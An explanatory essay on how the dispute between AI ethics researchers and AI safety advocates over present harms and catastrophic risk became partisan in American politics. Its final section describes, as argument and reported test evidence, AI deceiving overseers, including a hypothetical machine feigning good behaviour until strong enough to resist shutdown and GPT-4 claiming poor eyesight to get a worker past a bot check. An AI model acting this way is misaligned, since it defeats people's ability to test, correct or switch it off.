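# How the debate over catastrophic and present harms from AI became partisan

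## What the dispute was about and what it means for it to become political

Since about 2020, people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) have disagreed over which of its dangers should come first. Some stress catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Others stress present harms, the damage that deployed AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and fraud. A third group, the accelerationists, believes that companies should build AI faster and that most warnings about it do more harm than good. The dispute began among researchers and came to involve money and personal identity. It reached American party politics from about 2023, though the parties did not always divide the way the researchers had.

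One example of a present harm is surveillance in Xinjiang, in western China, where AI systems can track almost every aspect of the lives of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities, according to Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023). In a standard example of catastrophic risk, developers build a system that outperforms people at planning, persuasion and programming, give it a badly specified goal, and then find that they can neither correct it nor switch it off. No such catastrophe has happened, so the case for worrying about it rests on argument, forecasts and smaller warning signs.

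"Existential risk" properly means only the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent loss, though many writers use the term for this second kind of danger as a whole. An engineered pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity would recover.

### Labels that mislead

The labels "near-term" and "long-term", which researchers and journalists have often used for the two sets of problems, are poor. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, point out that bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, while failures to control AI systems may do serious harm within a decade, if they are not doing so already. The labels also make people with "near-term" concerns sound short-sighted and those with "long-term" concerns sound wise.

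The usual substitutes are not much better. "Ethics" suggests that the other side has no moral theory, but concern for future generations is a position in moral philosophy. "Safety", if it refers only to extinction, implies that a biased police system is not a safety matter for the people it misidentifies. "Alignment", the usual word for getting an AI system to do what people want, does not specify which people or which of their wants. It can also become a euphemism, and Bristow and colleagues think it odd to call a biased decision about someone's job or criminal record a mere "misalignment".

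There is a deeper trouble with the calendar words, which Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, traced to four separate choices that the words run together:

- **Capabilities:** whether to study today's systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether to study immediate effects or distant ones.
- **Certainty:** whether to study well-understood problems or speculative ones.
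- **Extremity:** whether to study harms of every size or only the very large.

A lending algorithm in use today might entrench an inequality for generations. Neither "near-term" nor "long-term" fits it, because the capability is current but the impact is distant. Prunkl and Whittlestone also describe an exchange in which this confusion arose. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. The researchers Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed they would come soon. The two sides actually disagreed about whether work on the problem was important and feasible now.

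The terms "catastrophic risk" and "present harms" are also imperfect. The first refers to severity and the second to timing, so a single danger could in principle be both. But they at least describe what each group is worried about.

### Two research communities

The AI ethics community consists of researchers and advocates who work mainly on fairness, accountability and the social effects of deployed systems. Its members come from computer science, law, philosophy, sociology and the social study of science and technology, among other fields. They were first concerned that institutions had begun to hand consequential decisions to software. In December 2014, Hardt and Barocas's workshop *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* covered machine learning in employment, healthcare, education and policing. By February 2018 it had grown into a conference in New York, now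 named ACM FAccT, which expected more than 450 people. One of its prize-winning papers examined a risk-scoring tool for calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The paper is typical of the field because it studied an existing system, used by a public agency, that could seriously affect families. A sister conference, AIES, also began in 2018.

The early field took money from the industry it studied. Google, Facebook's research arm and the MacArthur Foundation helped to pay for the 2018 conference. Industry funding became harder to defend after December 2020, when Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left the company in a dispute over a paper about large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. A year later she launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Its announcement, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute*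 (2021), promised work free of the large technology companies' influence and listed the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center as funders. In October 2025 ten foundations pledged $500 million over five years to a programme that prioritises democracy, education, culture, labour and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*.

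The AI safety community consists of researchers and advocates who work mainly on keeping increasingly capable AI systems under human control and preventing catastrophe. One of its two early centres was what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI more capable than people at any cognitive task. The institute did not turn to the danger such a system might pose until 2005, according to Campos and Schiff in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. The other centre was Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Both groups thought that aligning AGI with human values was an extremely hard technical problem, and they worked on it chiefly with philosophy and mathematics. From about 2015 a newer group, including the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano,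 began experimenting on actual machine-learning systems and was somewhat more hopeful about the problem.

Two ideas from moral philosophy shaped this community, and critics often treat them as its creed. Members of the effective altruism movement, which Oxford academics named in 2011, use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe was among the best ways to do this. Longtermism is, loosely, the view that people in the far future count morally as much as people alive now. Because there could be very many of them, a small reduction in the chance of extinction may outweigh a large present benefit, such as building a hospital, an example given by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch.

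A person can fear an AI catastrophe without holding either idea, simply because it might kill people alive today. According to *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on the effective altruism movement's forum, many former effective altruists now describe themselves only as people working on AI safety.

The safety community's money came from fewer donors. Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, became the main funder, and Campos and Schiff put its grants to the field at $330 million by 2023. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried also funded the field through his FTX Future Fund, which dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt. These totals are not directly comparable with the $500 million pledged in 2025, because that programme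 started later and also covers the arts and education.

Closeness to industry is the feature of AI safety that outsiders find hardest to understand. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, later Google's AI laboratory, to their first investor. Amodei led safety work at OpenAI, then left to start a rival company, Anthropic. Campos and Schiff compare this to environmental activists and oil executives working as close friends. These ties can be seen as useful influence over the companies building AI or as a conflict of interest, and both views appear often in the later quarrels.

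The two communities also met in different places. AI safety grew up on web forums such as LessWrong and through career advice, research prizes and forecasting, practices that *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes in detail. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) note in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that the field has no peer-reviewed conference exclusively its own. Its boundaries are also unsettled. The simplest definition of AI safety covers any project that aims to reduce harm from AI, which would include most of AI ethics, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that safety researchers do not consistently use the term that way.

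*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg, 2025) found that over 80% of research collaborations stay within either the AI safety or the AI ethics community. But the two now share a venue, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) recruited mainly through the association's 2026 conference. The participants were 32 technical researchers, 26 researchers who study technology in its social setting, 25 governance specialists and 10 people working in ethics and other normative fields.

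Two accusations recur in the disputes between these groups and with the accelerationists. The first, the distraction argument, is that attention to catastrophic risk takes attention, money or political will away from present harms. The second is regulatory capture, which means that companies shape, for their own benefit, the rules that should restrain them. Critics of the safety community have made both accusations, and accelerationists have emphasized the second.

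### What "partisan" can mean

A factual or technical question becomes politicised when it turns into a matter of group loyalty or party conflict. For example, researchers can test whether a given AI model can help a novice make a pathogen. Once that question is politicised, many people will answer it according to which side they are on.

Calling the AI debate "partisan" can mean three different things, each of which needs its own kind of evidence. Experts may form rival camps, which would appear in whom they cite, whom they write with and how they treat one another in public. Party leaders may take opposed positions, which would appear in votes, platforms and presidential orders. Or ordinary Democrats and Republicans may hold different opinions, which only surveys can establish. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, researchers can feud for years over a question that politicians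 haven't heard of, and party leaders can fight over a law that their voters agree about.

In September 2024 Bristow and colleagues judged that the divide among experts had not fully carried over into mainstream party politics. Both the left and the right included people who took the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously and people who dismissed it. They cited individual writers rather than polls, so their judgement covers public debate but not voters' opinions.

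### How opinions sort without hardening

Voters can divide by party without becoming more extreme. Political scientists distinguish polarisation, in which opinion moves from the middle to the extremes, from sorting, in which opinions and identities line up so that one predicts the others. Fiorina explains the difference with imaginary electorates in *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, and the same can be done for AI. Suppose 200 voters are split equally between two parties, and each voter wants stricter AI rules, wants looser ones or is unsure.

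| | Party A: stricter / unsure / looser | Party B: stricter / unsure / looser | All voters: stricter / unsure / looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 / 20 / 40 | 40 / 20 / 40 | 80 / 40 / 80 |
| After sorting alone | 70 / 20 / 10 | 10 / 20 / 70 | 80 / 40 / 80 |
| After polarisation alone | 50 / 0 / 50 | 50 / 0 / 50 | 100 / 0 / 100 |

Sorting, in which voters align their party with their opinions, can open a gap of 60 percentage points between the parties on stricter rules without changing the overall spread of opinion in the electorate. Polarisation alone can eliminate undecided voters while the parties' views remain identical to each other. A survey that reports only the party gap therefore cannot show whether the public has moved to the extremes.

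The sorted row could come about in several ways. Thirty people in each party might switch parties, or thirty in each might keep their party and change their minds about AI. Over a generation, older voters might die and be replaced by younger ones whose views better match their party. The research Fiorina reviews suggests that people more often adjust their opinions to fit their party than the reverse, although one study of abortion found that switching parties was more common.

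Voters learn which opinion fits their party largely from elite cues, signals from a party leader or other trusted figure about what their side thinks. Levendusky (2009), in *The Partisan Sort*, attributes sorting among American voters to leaders who defined their parties in increasingly polarised terms. Experiments support the mechanism. According to the research summarised in *Which Parties Can Lead Opinion?*, supporters become more likely to adopt a position when their party takes it, either from loyalty or because they infer that the party shares their interests. Supporters do not always follow, however. Two decades after building an influential model of how leaders shape public opinion, the political scientist Zaller wrote that the evidence for leaders' influence had never been stronger, but he called the overall picture mixed.

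Voters can take a long time to divide over an issue after their parties' leaders do. Fiorina reports that delegates to the two parties' conventions had begun to diverge on abortion before the Supreme Court's *Roe v. Wade* ruling of 1973, while ordinary Democrats and Republicans began to diverge only after 1992. At that pace, a split among leaders that opened in 2023 would not reach voters until the 2040s. Abortion may be an unusually slow case, but finding little difference between the parties' voters in 2026 surveys would not rule out a later split.

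### American institutions and the order of events

The Democrats are the main party of the American left and the Republicans of the right. Congress, which makes federal law, consists of the House of Representatives and the Senate. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so they usually need votes from both parties, though certain budget bills can pass with a simple majority. Party leaders have limited power over their members because voters choose the parties' candidates in primary elections.

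A president can veto bills and issue executive orders. These orders direct federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke them. Each state passes its own laws, which its governor can veto. Preemption occurs when a federal law or order blocks or overrides state laws on the same subject. It matters a great deal for AI because states have passed AI laws in areas where Congress has not.

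- **December 2020:** Timnit Gebru leaves Google.
- **November 2022:** FTX goes bankrupt, and OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
- **May 2023:** Leading researchers and company heads sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- **October 2023:** President Joe Biden, a Democrat, signs a broad executive order on AI.
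- **September 2024:** California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a state bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models.
- **January 2025:** President Donald Trump, a Republican, revokes Biden's order.
- **July 2025:** The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **December 2025:** Trump signs an order that directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.
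- **November 2026:** Americans vote in the first midterm congressional elections since the release of ChatGPT.

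## The case that extinction warnings were hype that drew attention from present harms

The pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction, both from the spring of 2023, angered many in the AI ethics community. They had spent years documenting how deployed systems harmed people, and now some of the most famous figures in the field were on television discussing the end of humanity.

These critics generally argue that AI already harms people, as public evidence shows, while an AI catastrophe is speculation. In their view, talk of dangerously powerful AI still suits the companies that sell AI, because it makes their products sound powerful and lets them blame a machine for what they chose to build and release. The critics add that the people who worry most about extinction tend to be well paid and well educated, so biased policing software is unlikely to hurt them. Their last point,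 the distraction argument, is that legislators, journalists and donors have limited attention, so the time they spend on extinction is time they don't spend on people whom AI harms today.

### Present evidence and distant danger

The evidence of present harm is the firmest part of the case. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft because facial recognition software had wrongly identified him as the thief. Billy Perrigo reported in Time in January 2023 that Kenyan workers earning less than $2 an hour had read descriptions of torture and child abuse so that OpenAI could make ChatGPT less toxic. When the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google that May and began to warn about AI, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, replied that experts had been warning of real, present risks for years. They urged readers to recognise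 "when sci-fi is dressed up as science".

That summer, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers made a careful case that catastrophe is speculative, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They granted for the sake of argument that someone might build a superintelligence, and considered how it could kill everyone. In natural history, they wrote, one species wipes out another by competing with it for resources, hunting it or altering its environment. They argued that AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its chips and electricity, and it would go on needing them until machines ran every mine, port and power station. It could hunt people only if it controlled weapons of mass destruction. As for the environment, people decide how many data centres to build. They called these obstacles checkpoints, where people would see the danger growing and could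 step in.

The weakness in this argument is its assumption that people would notice and act in time. A system that could deceive or persuade its operators might get past a checkpoint that seems secure in theory. Richards and colleagues anticipated this objection and answered that the best remedy is to fight the scams and manipulation that AI already makes possible. That is sensible, but it does not show that the same defences would work against a far more capable system.

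Another argument concerns the behaviour of the people issuing the warnings. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientists Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that if the signatories of the extinction statement really believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. This is more awkward for the executives who signed than for signatories who feared later systems or had called for a halt. An executive might also keep building because they believe less careful rivals would carry on regardless, though that belief suits the executive's own interests.

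Richards and colleagues compared the argument that the stakes alone justify guarding against extinction to Pascal's wager, which holds that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the calculation can override every other concern. Governments do not reason this way about asteroids, which are a known threat but get little money. However, the comparison to Pascal's wager works only if the probability of an AI catastrophe is tiny, which the signatories disputed.

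The distraction argument holds that attention and legislation are scarce. Richards and colleagues noted that governments pass a limited number of laws each year and that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. Policies can also conflict. A ban on the open release of AI models might make it harder for a dangerous system to spread beyond human control, but it would also make models harder for outsiders to inspect and could help a few companies dominate the market. Richards and colleagues objected to making the risk of extinction a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they did not want research on it to stop.

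The usual reply is that people can care about two things at once. Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that both kinds of danger deserve discussion. A person can plainly attend to both, but it is less clear that a congressional committee with time for one AI bill can. Even so, limited time does not by itself show that warnings of catastrophe took attention or resources from work on present harms, which is an empirical question.

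### "Stochastic Parrots" and the departures from Google

Much of the anger in 2023 went back to a paper that Google had tried to stop, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). They submitted it to the FAccT conference in October 2020, according to Sánchez García and Gasser in *Stochastic Parrots*, and it appeared the following March. They asked whether language models had become too big. They argued that training such models uses a great deal of money and energy, that huge collections of internet text over-represent dominant viewpoints and encode biases against marginalised groups, and that the datasets had grown faster than anyone could document them.

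"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" uses the term "stochastic parrot" for a program that strings words together according to patterns in its training text, without reference to meaning. Because the output is fluent, readers supply the meaning themselves and trust the text too much. One of the paper's examples is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". The paper made the modest recommendation that developers weigh the environmental and financial costs first, choose and document their data carefully, and explore research directions other than ever larger models.

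Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru set conditions, including that Google tell her who had objected, and said that if they were not met, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. The two sides disagree mainly about what to call this. Gebru says that Google fired her, while *Against TESCREALISM* says that she resigned, as do other critics.

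Margaret Mitchell, who led the Ethical AI team with Gebru, then used a script to search her own work email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files outside the company. The published paper lists its fourth author as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". In slides for a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2022), Bender credits Mitchell by her real name, along with three other contributors who are not listed on the paper.

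Many in AI ethics concluded that a company would pay for ethics research only until the research threatened a product, and they remembered who had stayed quiet. When Hinton left Google to wide acclaim, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a former organiser of employee protests at Google, pointed out that he had not stood up for Gebru and Mitchell when he had something to lose. Hinton had told CNN that their concerns were not as existentially serious as machines taking over.

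Whittaker answered, in an interview with Fast Company in May 2023, that under this standard a risk does not count as large until the most privileged people feel threatened, even though low-paid workers, Black people, women and disabled people were already at risk. Her argument helps explain why some dangers get attention sooner than others, but not how likely extinction is. Extinction would also kill the people she was speaking for.

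### The statement of March 2023 and Nature's editorial

*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) answered the pause letter within three days. It agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. It also complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the rapid spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. That was a little unfair, since the letter did ask whether machines should be allowed to flood information channels with propaganda. But the letter proposed nothing for the workers who filtered a chatbot's output or the artists whose pictures had trained an image generator.

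Their main argument was that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." Phrases such as "powerful digital minds," they argued, encourage readers to imagine a being behind the text, trust the text too readily, and blame the machine when something goes wrong. They also argued that companies had chosen to run the AI race for profit and that regulation could change those choices, so society did not have to adapt as if the race's course were fixed. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs and answer for what their products generate. They wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers and migrants facing automated border surveillance, to have a say in place of technology executives and academics who depend on Silicon Valley money.

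Holding developers liable for harm was also among the pause letter's proposals. The two groups were closer on policy than their language suggests.

In June 2023 Nature, a leading scientific journal, made the distraction argument in an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which brings investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. They also argued that this image lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Amba Kak, the director of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social consequences, told the journal that industry leaders' open letters were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". The editors wanted Britain's upcoming AI summit to include researchers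 who study AI's harms and people from the communities most at risk of them.

*Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on Marginal Revolution, called the worriers "AGI Doomster Twitter" but took their side because Nature's editorial had dismissed the danger without engaging with it. Price and Connelly, who had both directed Cambridge research centres that study such risks, replied more fully in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). They argued that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers estimated about 1 in 100. For a technology that might threaten everyone, Price and Connelly suggested a crude upper limit of about one in 10 million, the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight. Nature's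 editors had no body of expertise that could show the risk from AI was that low.

That is a strong answer to the headline but a weaker one to the editors' two reasons, which concern the political effects of doomsday talk and could be right even if the risk were considerable. The Challenger comparison also makes the case for AI risk look stronger than it is, as Price and Connelly partly acknowledged. The engineers who warned about the shuttle had designed the system whose failure they predicted, whereas nobody has built the AI that people fear.

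### TESCREAL and the ancestry of AI safety

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, went further and traced the idea of building or fearing AGI to a "bundle" of seven movements. They named it TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want technology to enhance human beings radically. Extropians, singularitarians and cosmists have closely related hopes, including a self-improving superintelligence and the settlement of space. Rationalists belong to the community around Yudkowsky that tries to reason more accurately. Torres said in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that the acronym began as a convenience, because figures such as Bostrom had ties to nearly every one of the movements.

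Gebru and Torres argue that twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to improve humanity through selective breeding, developed transhumanism as a more ambitious form of eugenics, and that the other movements in the TESCREAL bundle drew on its ideas or shared its members. They also argue that these movements kept the eugenicists' prejudices. Jaiswal (2025) summarises their paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle* and reports that they point to a preoccupation with IQ and to support for Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and intelligence. They trace tens of billions of dollars to current and former billionaires in or near these circles. According to the short version on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* page, the result is AI systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, built by people who use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

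On this view, people who fear AGI and people who want it sooner belong in the same group because both expect a future of digital minds and space colonies. They differ mainly on how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Torres, 2023) recounts that the accelerationist investor Marc Andreessen took the label "TESCREAList" as a compliment and for a time used it on his Twitter profile.

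The standard reply is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Philosophers call the assumption that it does the genetic fallacy. *Against TESCREALISM* illustrates the fallacy with an invented ideology, "Demotism", which groups democracy with fascism and communism because all three claim to speak for the people. Anyone could then discredit democracy by listing the crimes of the other two.

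Brennan, a more generous critic, thinks in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the concept does explain something. An outsider to Silicon Valley may notice assumptions that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share, just as a medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common, such as choosing leaders by vote. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to treat shared assumptions as a single creed. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Most of them also expect very powerful AI well before 2100, so they are not generally acting on one-in-a-billion chances, as the comparison with Pascal's wager would suggest. For Brennan the real disagreement is factual. Whether people put AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they think it could cause extinction within 30 years, whatever their philosophy.

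Ancestry can still help explain why certain people got funding, or which prejudices a community has failed to examine, but it is not evidence about whether engineers will be able to control a system more capable than themselves. The best argument that Jaiswal reports, which does not depend on the history, is that engineers can test a product against a defined purpose, but nobody can write adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. Many AI safety researchers would agree.

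Gebru also had a practical objection. She told Truthdig that people with these beliefs had once been a fringe she could avoid, but had come to dominate the field's funding and were, in effect, preventing her from doing her job.

### Politico's reporting on Open Philanthropy

In October 2023 the reporter Brendan Bordelon began a series in Politico that supported the distraction argument by tracing the funding behind AI policy staff in Washington. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, through a programme run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had incubated. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three chief allies on AI legislation: the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy, according to *The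 truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). So did Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who had proposed licences for AI developers, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay for such staff.

Critics inferred from these public facts that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would bind AI companies now. They had some grounds for suspicion, because Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and spent nearly $3 million on Horizon's first class of fellows. But the salaries show only an opportunity for influence, and Lazzaro identifies no bill that a fellow changed.

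Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that the institute took no policy positions and refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. Fellows and their hosts chose the work, which included auditing AI tools for equity, a standard concern of AI ethics. Open Philanthropy denied any active part in screening, training or placing the fellows, according to the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation. These answers rule out direct instruction but not a subtler effect, since a funder can shape a debate by choosing which kind of expertise to pay for.

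Later evidence complicates the charge that the network served industry. Horizon had by then placed nine fellows with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Two of its published profiles mention work on export controls, which stop American companies from selling advanced chips to China. While hosting a fellow, the office of the Republican senator Jim Banks joined the office of the Democrat Elizabeth Warren in challenging the chipmaker Nvidia over its dealings in China. Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that other new groups with ties to effective altruism wanted limits on developing advanced models. Such policies might still favour the largest AI developers over smaller ones, but the industry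 as a whole would hardly ask for them.

The stronger case for influence concerned RAND, a research institute that advises the government. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts for Biden's executive order on AI, especially the section requiring developers to report on their most powerful models. RAND acknowledged only that it had made initial recommendations for some provisions. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a grant of $5.5 million to RAND and a further $10.5 million in the month Biden signed the order. So a group with safety funding probably did help write federal policy, though the order also covered civil rights, workers and privacy.

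In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), cited the reporting in a letter demanding that RAND explain its role. He wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies"; most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Cruz also treated Biden's safety rules as a cover for censorship and listed misinformation among the supposed harms used as a pretext. Gebru and her colleagues had wanted stricter rules on synthetic media. They had made their criticism because government did too little about present harms, but it became part of an argument for government to do less.

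### Low estimates of AI capability after 2025

By 2025 this critique had led to two rather different positions. In *The AI Con*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, formerly of Google's Ethical AI team and now at DAIR, treat "AI" as a marketing term for a collection of unrelated technologies. They describe chatbots as machines that extrude synthetic text, and they regard people who promise utopia and people who predict doom as part of the same sales campaign. They advise readers to ask who profits, refuse the products where possible and mock the hype.

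Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor think AI matters a great deal. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares it to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society because factories, offices and laws had to change first. They expect people to stay in control through familiar means such as audits, monitoring and cybersecurity. Because they regard catastrophic loss of control as speculative, they would rather make society resilient to many kinds of harm than restrict who may build powerful models.

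AI progress has weakened the first position. In 2020 Bender and the linguist Alexander Koller tried the problem "three plus five equals" on GPT-2, an early language model, and argued that it was beyond any system trained only on text. That same year OpenAI's GPT-3, which was trained only on text, added two-digit numbers almost without error. By late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and often finished software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. If defenders reply that none of this amounts to understanding, the parrot metaphor no longer predicts what the systems will be unable to do, though readers had taken it as a reason to expect little from them.

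Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions have held up better, because their main forecast concerns the speed of adoption, and a model can prove a theorem years before hospitals can use it safely. They too look over-cautious in places. They expected AI to far outperform people at relatively few cognitive tasks, and mathematical proof now seems to be a task where it does.

If AI really is powerful, companies that call it powerful are describing it accurately, even when the description helps them raise money. That makes the charge that extinction warnings are hype much weaker. The complaints about wrongful arrests, underpaid workers and unaccountable companies still stand, and are arguably more pressing, since employers and police forces have more reason to use more capable systems.

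## The case that catastrophic risk was real and belonged to no party

The people who warned of an AI catastrophe believed that AI was quickly becoming more capable, that nobody had a reliable way to control a system more capable than its makers, and that losing control of one could kill everyone. They thought it unwise to wait for proof, since the proof might be the catastrophe itself. They did not see their warnings as a distraction from AI's present harms. Many also expected the issue to stay out of party politics, because AI would threaten Democrats and Republicans alike and neither party seemed to have a reason to play the danger down.

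### Why control might fail

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, divides the argument into a claim about capabilities and a claim about motivations. The first is that people can build a machine far better than themselves at whatever a takeover requires, and may do so soon. He argues that evolution produced the human brain by a crude search, and that it would be bizarre if that search had found the most intelligent design possible. The timing is much less certain. In 2020 the most ambitious forecast put the median date for such a breakthrough about three decades away, but by 2024 people in and around the leading laboratories often expected it within ten years.

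The claim about motivations is that such a machine may pursue goals that conflict with human welfare unless its developers make sure that it doesn't. It rests on two ideas. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a brilliant machine could devote itself to making paper clips. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, almost any goal gives a machine reasons to gather resources and to keep people from switching it off or changing its goal. A machine whose goal conflicts with its developers' wishes may also have a reason to deceive them by behaving well until it is strong enough to act against them, so tests of its behaviour may not distinguish it from a safe system.

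The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that killing people to make paper clips is wrong. Häggström replies that this confuses facts with values, because a machine could understand human morality without adopting it. He also argues that software can do harm without robots by getting people to act for it. In a test, GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, claimed to have poor eyesight to persuade a human worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. That is early evidence that a system might talk its way past the checkpoints Richards and colleagues relied on.

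Häggström grants that the claim about motivations is not proven. The theory's weak point in 2023 was that it describes a machine with a stable goal, and it was far from clear that a chatbot had one.

Many people in AI safety had made their case with longtermism. Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument but is no longer enthusiastic about using it in public. He thinks talking about generations thousands of years away is a roundabout way to tell people that AI might kill them and their families within years. The case is also easier to make across party lines without longtermism.

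### The pause letter and the one-sentence statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) responded to this worry by calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit. The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power and public money for safety research. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published a few days later, explained that they did not want to stop AI research in general or withdraw products already on sale.

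Over 1,100 people signed the letter early on, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Fortune (2023). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, also signed, as Mila, the Quebec institute he founded, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The total later passed 31,000. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" to support its claim about profound risks, but the researchers who wrote that paper rebuked the letter. The heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not sign, and no leading laboratory paused.

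Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a single 22-word sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence did not call for a pause or a new regulator, and it set no deadline.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was deliberately kept to one sentence. A longer text would have lost everyone who disagreed with one of its remedies. Its preamble explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. A researcher who worries in private may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, and a list of eminent colleagues who share that worry makes it safer to speak.

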